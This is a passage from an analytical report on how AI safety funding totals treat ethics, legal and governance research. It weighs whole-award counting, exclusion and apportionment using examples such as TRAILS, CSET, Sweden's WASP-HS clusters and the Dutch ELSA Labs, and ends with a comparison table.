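The Swedish governance figure covers the clusters on regulation and politics, and the larger figure adds the welfare cluster. The Dutch figure covers the labs for defence, public safety and health, assuming all their work is meant to reduce harm. That assumption is generous to the public safety lab. Dutch funding for governance alone is unclear because several labs do legal research and no published budget separates it.

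The NOK 400 million for Norway covers TRUST and SURE-AI, two centres whose stated aims include safety. Anyone who accepted the minister's explanation would count all six centres, including the research on music, for a total of NOK 1.17 billion. Applying the narrower rules would require the centres' internal budgets.

A separate budget makes it easy to count either all social research as safety funding or none of it. A compiler can include or exclude the SEK 765 million for WASP-HS without estimating what share of a professor's time went to ethics. But a compiler who thinks only some social research counts still has to read the project descriptions, because the donors separated the humanities from computing, not safety from everything else. Some computing work may also be in the humanities budget, since WASP-HS includes data scientists and has a project on fairness in synthetic medical data.

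Separate budgets can also make a country seem to spend less on safety than one that funds the same research through mixed centres. Under whole-award counting, funding for a Norwegian lawyer who studies liability for AI accidents at TRUST is counted as part of a NOK 200 million safety award. Funding for a Swedish lawyer who studies the same question in the cluster on regulation is not counted, because it comes from a programme for the humanities and social sciences.

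## Should the research count? The arguments tested against the cases

In the cases so far, similar research counts as AI safety in one place and not in another, often because of who paid for it. Practice alone can't show which treatment is right. People argue for counting ethics, legal and governance research, for excluding it, and for counting part of it. Most of these arguments hold up, but each supports a narrower claim than the rule it is meant to defend.

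### Laws can reduce the same risks as engineering

The usual argument for counting governance research has three premises:

1. A safety total measures spending on reducing harm from AI.
2. Laws and institutions can reduce the same harms as technical work.
3. Research helps people design better laws and institutions.

Money for this research therefore belongs in the total. Open Philanthropy reasoned in roughly this way when it paid for governance work out of its AI risk budget, and other safety donors agree. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists liability laws, labelling requirements and off-switches for AI among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An off-switch shows why the two kinds of work are hard to separate, since an engineer has to build it and a law may have to make companies install it.

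GCRI extends the argument to ethics. In its comments to the White House, it points out that developers make ethical choices when they select an algorithm, its scale, its training data and its uses, so ethical and legal work should not be "tacked on as an afterthought". It also asks whose values an AI system should follow. A system built to serve one person needs a different design from one built to serve society, so engineers can't complete the design without some answer to that question.

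The claim that research leads to better laws is the weak point. The genome project's ELSI researchers had no clear route to policymakers, and Congress took fifteen years to act on genetic discrimination after their task force reported. GCRI itself complains that research on AI governance has often focused more on general principles than on how to apply them, and another paper arguing that AI should be fair may well not protect anyone.

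This is a good reason for donors to choose grants carefully, but not much of a reason for a compiler to exclude them. A safety total measures spending, and compilers already count plenty of technical safety research that produces no useful results.

The argument fails for research that was never about reducing harm, such as the TRAILS study of how jurors judge copyright cases and the genome working group's proposed research on free will. So it supports counting much of governance and ELSI research, but not all of it.

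### Technical findings protect nobody until someone uses them

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, give a second reason to count governance. They write that nobody would know how to make advanced autonomous AI safe if companies built it today, and that even if somebody did, governments would lack the institutions to enforce safe practices. A company racing its rivals may skip an expensive safety method if nothing obliges it to use one. Technical research would then reduce harm only in combination with rules, so a total that covers only technical research would leave out part of the work needed to reduce harm.

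Suppose researchers develop a reliable test of whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, but running it delays each release by a month, so a company that uses it falls behind competitors that don't. Someone has to work out who should run the test, what result should stop a release, and how an outsider could check that the company reported the result honestly. Researchers at GovAI do this kind of work. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, they developed frameworks for outside reviewers to check whether AI companies keep their own safety commitments.

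One reply is that the argument would make far too much count as safety funding. Safety research also depends on electricity, computer chips and mathematics teachers, and nobody adds those to a safety total. A second reply is that companies respond to rules, not to research about them, so there is a stronger case for counting an inspector's salary as safety spending than for counting a grant to the professor who proposed the inspections. Companies also adopt some safety methods without any legal duty, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions.

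These replies narrow the argument but don't refute it. Research on how to get safety methods used, such as GovAI's compliance reviews, is connected closely enough to the engineering to count. A survey of whether people trust chatbots is not, though it might count for other reasons.

### The call to spend a third on safety and ethical use

The third argument for counting ethics is that people often compare safety spending with a target, and if the target includes ethics, the spending total must include it too.

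The best-known target comes from the same paper by Bengio and colleagues, published in October 2023, shortly before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its 24 authors asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". They called this comparable to funding for capabilities, although a funder that gave exactly a third could still spend twice as much on capabilities. According to The Logic, Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

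A revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in *Science* in May 2024 and kept the one-third target. Its authors included legal scholars and social scientists as well as AI researchers (University of Oxford, 2024).

A total that excludes ethics can't be measured against this target. Suppose a government spends $300 million a year on AI research: $200 million on capabilities, $60 million on technical safety, and $40 million on research into ethical use. It meets the target exactly, because safety and ethics together receive $100 million, a third of the budget. A compiler who excludes ethics would report that the government spends only 20% on safety and has missed the target. Removing the ethics money from the whole budget as well only raises the figure to 23%. Either way, the government would look negligent even though it had met the target.

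A summary can easily drop half of the target. VentureBeat reported that the authors wanted a third of budgets to go to "AI safety" and gave the full wording only further down, so a reader who stopped early would have measured spending against a different target.

A defender of exclusion could reply that "ethical use" here means engineering. In the 2023 paper, the authors call for this spending in a passage on technical research, straight after listing five problems: overseeing capable systems, making them robust, understanding how they work, testing them for dangerous abilities, and preparing for new kinds of failure. They discuss governance separately and don't give a spending target for it. If this reading is right, a computer scientist's work on teaching a model to refuse unethical requests counts towards the one-third target, but a law professor's research doesn't.

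That is a plausible reading of the 2023 text, but the *Science* version is harder to read that way. Its list of research problems also covers reducing bias, reflecting the values of the people AI affects, and assessing risk in its social context. The last would be difficult without social scientists. Neither version clearly includes legal research on, say, liability.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and Western countries, issued a similar call the same month after a meeting in Oxford, but divided the work differently. IDAIS (2023) asked leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on AI safety, and asked governments to fund "AI safety and governance research" at universities and nonprofits in at least the same proportion. A government's governance grants therefore count towards this target,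 but a company's governance spending might not, and neither request mentions ethics.

Few budgets are detailed enough to test against any of these targets. A third of the US government's $3.3 billion request for AI research in fiscal 2025 would be about $1.1 billion, but the published tables don't show how much was for safety or ethics. Sweden's two Wallenberg programmes are easier to check, although they are private and the call was addressed to companies and public funders. The humanities and social science programme, WASP-HS, accounts for about a sixth of their combined yearly funding. If all of it counted as research on ethical use, the foundations would be halfway to the one-third target before counting any safety research in the technical programme, whereas they would start from zero if ethics didn't count.

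Ethics research may also become less relevant to safety targets, because some newer proposals would reserve a share of computing power for safety instead of a share of money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that computing accounts for most of AI companies' expenses. Interviews and legal research need hardly any computing power, so they would contribute almost nothing to such a target, however useful they were.

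### A total that shows only technical work

The simplest argument for exclusion is that some totals are supposed to show how much technical safety work exists. Governance and ethics research doesn't add to that work, so including it makes the technical field look bigger than it is.

The effect can be large. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. By these estimates, the combined total grew by 175% in three years, while the technical part grew by 100%. A donor deciding whether the world has enough alignment researchers needs the technical figure.

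The argument is sound, but it only justifies leaving governance research out of a total labelled "technical AI safety funding". It doesn't show that governance research isn't safety research. It also applies to all governance work, so anyone who uses it to exclude the TRAILS governance projects must also exclude GovAI and the think tank CSET.

A second version of the argument depends on how directly the research makes AI safer. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project that tracks research trends, defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. Public policy research is less likely to qualify because it is usually about "shaping incentives for other actors". Arguments about what fairness means don't qualify, but methods for making a system follow a particular definition of fairness do.

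Directness is a useful test, but it doesn't separate engineering from social research. The Observatory includes work on bias, user training and some governance measures if they affect how a system performs. It excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, although that is engineering. The TRAILS study of false health advice might qualify under this definition, but much of the policy research at CSET, the Observatory's parent organisation, probably wouldn't. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), CSET has received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy. That money can therefore count as safety funding in a list of grants even when the resulting papers don't count as safety research.

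Directness is also a matter of degree. Interpretability research, such as work on how a language model represents facts, doesn't make any product safer until a developer uses the results. If a delay of several years between research and benefit disqualifies a policy paper, it should disqualify a lot of interpretability research too.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Another argument for excluding most ELSI research is that a safety total should measure work on catastrophic risk. Most of this research is about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and doesn't mention catastrophe.

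The description of ELSI research is largely accurate. None of the 17 TRAILS seed grants classified earlier mentions a catastrophic risk, and none of Norway's six AI centres presents such risks as a subject.

Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about extreme risks, but they reject the choice between these and present risks. They argue that present and emerging risks "often share similar mechanisms, patterns, and solutions". A law requiring companies to report serious AI failures, for example, could first cover wrongful arrests based on face recognition and later cover models that evade human control. But the overlap isn't complete, and a better way to measure gender bias in loan decisions probably wouldn't help anyone stop a model from escaping its developer's computers.

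A more serious problem for the argument is that it also excludes a lot of engineering, such as work on safer drones and self-driving cars, which has no stated link to catastrophe either. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an early count that applied the rule strictly, included only organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It left out mainstream computer science on verification and control, partly because the relevance of that work was so hard to assess. A compiler who excludes sociology because it doesn't address catastrophe, but still counts drone engineering, is applying the rule inconsistently.

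The rule also rewards applicants for their wording. A researcher who studies how hospitals detect faulty AI could mention extreme risks in the proposal without changing the project. Reading the planned methods would help, but that takes time.

There is also a case for reporting present harms and catastrophic risks separately, even if both count. Some critics of the safety field argue that its focus on speculative disasters takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. If it is right, the two kinds of research compete for funding, and a combined total could stay the same while money moved from one to the other.

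The two aims can also conflict inside a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes recent experiments in which training a model to improve in one respect, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made it worse in others. Adding up the money spent on each therefore doesn't tell us whether the resulting systems are better overall. This is a reason not to rely on any single total, even one that covers only engineering, because all of that training is technical work.

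### What goes into the capabilities figure

Figures for capabilities spending rarely list social research separately, and few people assume they include any. According to this argument, counting funding for lawyers and sociologists only on the safety side would make the gap between capabilities and safety spending look smaller than it is.

The premise is only partly true, because investment in AI companies also pays for their lawyers and policy staff. But these cost so little compared with computing that including them barely changes the figure.

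Suppose a country spends $100 million on safety and $10 billion on capabilities, and each figure includes $30 million for social research. The ratio of safety to capabilities spending is 1 to 100. Removing social research from the safety figure alone changes the ratio to 1 to 143, and removing it from both figures changes it to 1 to 142, so almost all the difference comes from the safety figure.

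The choice matters more in public research programmes, where social research can also be a substantial part of the capabilities budget. A comparison of Norway's safety centres with its other centres, for example, would include social research on both sides. The argument therefore supports using one rule for both the safety and capabilities figures, but not necessarily a rule that excludes social research.

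### Counting a share

Apportionment has the simplest justification, which is that a funding total should reflect what the money was spent on. It can exclude TRAILS's work on teaching tools for music and art while including social research that may well reduce harm.

NSF assigned part of the budget of its large nanotechnology centres to risk research, and Open Philanthropy guessed what share of its early grants had supported governance. The main objection to counting by share is that funders rarely publish the shares, so an outsider has to guess.

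The staff counts in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* show how far off an estimate can be. The compiler estimated what fraction of each non-technical organisation worked on AI safety, and listed 25 full-time staff for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre. A researcher there replied that the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of the total was relevant to governing very powerful AI. That would be about six people. The compiler offered to lower the estimate.

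Another reader pointed out an error in the opposite direction. The count leaves out the many people who do safety research at universities and other organisations that don't call themselves AI safety groups. Deciding more carefully how much of each listed organisation to count can't fix that.

A harder objection is that one project may have several aims, so there may be no correct share of its cost to count as safety funding. For example, a $500,000 study of how people use a medical chatbot might spend $50,000 on questions about whether people trust the chatbot, $50,000 on tests of whether they follow dangerous advice, and $400,000 on recruiting participants and running the sessions for both.

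If only the tests count as safety, their share could be $50,000, the amount the researchers would save by dropping them, or $450,000, the cost of running them as a separate study. Splitting the shared costs equally gives $250,000. All three answers are defensible, and a more detailed budget wouldn't show which is right.

A project with two aims is a problem only when one aim qualifies and the other doesn't. A compiler who accepts both governance and technical safety can count a study of both in full. For the remaining projects, publishing a range from $50,000 to $450,000 would be more honest than picking the middle. Congress's auditors instead classified nanotechnology projects by their primary purpose, which gives a single number but counts each project either in full or not at all.

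### How separate are the two fields?

If ethics researchers and safety researchers worked on different problems, someone compiling AI safety funding figures could exclude one group without losing much. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, Carnegie Mellon University, March 2026) is the fullest comparison of the two groups' subjects. It compares 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety.

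The ethics papers came from the two main conferences in that field, from 2018 onwards. No peer-reviewed conference is only for AI safety, so the researchers extended an existing collection of safety papers with work from some individual authors and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and GovAI. The researchers stopped collecting on 9 July 2025.

They first used software to compare the words in titles and abstracts. Then they listed in detail the risks each field studies and the remedies it proposes. One of them read all 3,550 abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories, choosing both from the paper's own field and from the two fields combined. Using the combined categories showed where the fields overlap, because an ethics paper could receive a safety label.

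Many subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers studied discrimination far more than anything else. They also wrote about algorithms that manage workers and people who have no way to challenge an automated decision. Safety researchers studied outsiders who tamper with the reward signals a system learns from, and systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Ethics researchers often used methods that involve the affected public, but safety researchers almost never did.

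But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- AI decisions that people can't interpret or explain
- poorly specified requirements for what a system should do
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- inadequate governance
- too little information about training data
- systems that meet conditions different from those in their training data
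- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often work on these problems for different reasons. In governance, ethics researchers mostly ask who is liable and how to hold them accountable, while safety researchers are more concerned with keeping systems reliable. Both want explanations, ethics researchers so that people can respond when a system fails and safety researchers to prevent the failure.

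The abstracts also became more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. The researchers caution that some of the recent change could be due to AI writing tools, which may be making all scientific prose more alike.

The study's method of collecting papers affects its result. It selected ethics papers by conference but safety papers largely by employer, so a policy paper from GovAI counted as safety research because of where its authors worked. This may explain some of the overlap on governance. The study also left out law and philosophy journals, where a lot of ELSI research appears.

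Co-authorship studies show a deeper division. Roytburg and Miller, who found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, started with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 about safety or ethics. Only 609 of these, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written a paper with the next. Five steps connected 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers to each other, compared with 21.5% when the two labels were assigned at random.

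Contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were assigned at random, so most of the concentration seems to be a feature of academic networks in general, where a few professors write papers with a great many people. The fields are also less separate than the headline figure suggests, since 51% of the authors in the network had a publication record that matched keywords from both.

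Both studies can be right, because researchers can work on the same problem without collaborating. The shared problems are a reason to count some ethics research as safety, and the separate authorship makes projects easier to tell apart. If fewer than one paper in ten mixes the two fields, someone compiling funding totals from project-level budgets could probably classify most of the money without splitting any project between ethics and safety.

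### What papers can't show about money

None of this research measures funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of companies, philanthropists and governments on the divide as an open question. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding streams as one cause of the divide, but their data cover only authors and papers.

A field's share of papers can't be used as its share of spending. A safety paper may require training a large model, while a legal article mostly requires a salary. Companies also do a lot of research that they never publish. Semafor reports the Emerging Technology Observatory's estimate that safety accounts for about 2% of AI research papers worldwide. That doesn't mean safety gets 2% of research money, so the figure can't meaningfully be compared with the one-third target.

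*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 analysis, measures the safety share of AI companies' publications. It opens by warning that this measurement is accurate but has a dubious connection to what readers want to know, which is how much the companies invest in safety.

Timing is also a problem. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field based on 323 documented events, finds that money and research attention rarely rise and fall at the same time, and that one tends to follow the other by years. A new funding programme for AI ethics might therefore have no visible effect on that year's papers.

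Researchers can also share a grant without writing papers together. NSF pays the engineers and governance experts at TRAILS from the same $20 million, even if they never write one together. They would then appear as two communities in a co-authorship study, although the grant database lists their funding as a single amount.

### Can a count include a think tank and leave out an institute?

Published safety totals often include governance research at think tanks such as GovAI and CSET but leave out governance work at public institutes such as TRAILS. Someone compiling a total could defend this difference by pointing to the researchers' discipline, the risk they want to reduce, or who funds the work.

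Researchers' disciplines don't work as a test of what counts as AI safety funding. A rule that admitted only engineers would exclude the Alignment Project's two economists and much of GovAI's research, which is policy analysis. Yet it might admit one of the TRAILS governance projects, on how mature fields divide responsibility for risk, because Zoe Szajnfarber, who is studying the question, is an engineer.

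The risk a project is meant to address is a much better reason for counting it or leaving it out. GovAI's researchers study whether the companies that build the most powerful models keep their promises. Another TRAILS project examines how local officials in Maryland and Washington, D.C., apply general AI principles. A compiler interested in catastrophic risk can reasonably count the GovAI research and leave out the TRAILS project.

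But the compiler then has to use the same test everywhere. That test would probably remove some of CSET's research on competition between great powers, along with the drone and car projects at TRAILS. It would add the Ford Foundation's grant for a working group on AI policy, if "long-term harms" in the grant's description includes catastrophic ones. Szajnfarber's project would be borderline, since lessons from other dangerous technologies could apply to very powerful AI.

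The funder's identity is in principle the weakest ground for deciding whether research counts. If GovAI's compliance researchers moved to TRAILS and continued the same project with NSF money, the project would be just as likely to prevent harm. The funder is still a useful clue, because Coefficient Giving rejects governance proposals that have no likely relevance to catastrophic risks, a test that NSF grants haven't had to pass. Someone compiling funding data with little time could start from Coefficient Giving's list, as long as they call the result "grants from AI safety donors" and not "AI safety funding".

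So a count can include the think tank and exclude the institute's governance work only on the basis of the risk each project addresses. The compiler would have to check individual projects at both organizations.

### One rule at a time

The table applies each rule to three public and three philanthropic examples. The amounts are in different currencies and cover different periods, so they should not be added. The amounts for TRAILS, the British grants and the Swedish clusters are the rough estimates given earlier. In the whole-award column, a grant counts as safety funding if its stated aims or the donor's reasons include safety.

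| Example | Whole-award counting | Exclusion | Apportionment, governance qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | | | |
| TRAILS, US, 2023 to 2028 | $20 million | $5 million to $5.8 million | $7.9 million to $10 million |
| Systemic AI Safety grants, UK, first phase | £4 million | £1.6 million to £2.6 million | £1.6 million to £4 million |
| Five ELSA Labs, Netherlands, five to six years from 2022 | 0 | Close to 0 | Unclear |
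| **Philanthropic** | | | |
| CSET founding grant, US, five years from 2019 | $55 million | At most $5.5 million | At least $49.5 million |
| Ford Foundation policy working group, US, approved 2023 | $200,000 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Five WASP-HS clusters, Sweden, five years | 0 | 0 | SEK 57 million |

TRAILS and CSET are the easiest pair to compare because both awards are in dollars and last about five years. Under whole-award counting, CSET adds almost three times as much to the total as TRAILS. Under exclusion, the two add roughly the same amount, and TRAILS may well add more, because Open Philanthropy put the governance share of the CSET grant above 90%. If governance qualifies, CSET adds at least five times as much as TRAILS. A total that includes $55 million for CSET and nothing for TRAILS doesn't match any of the three columns.
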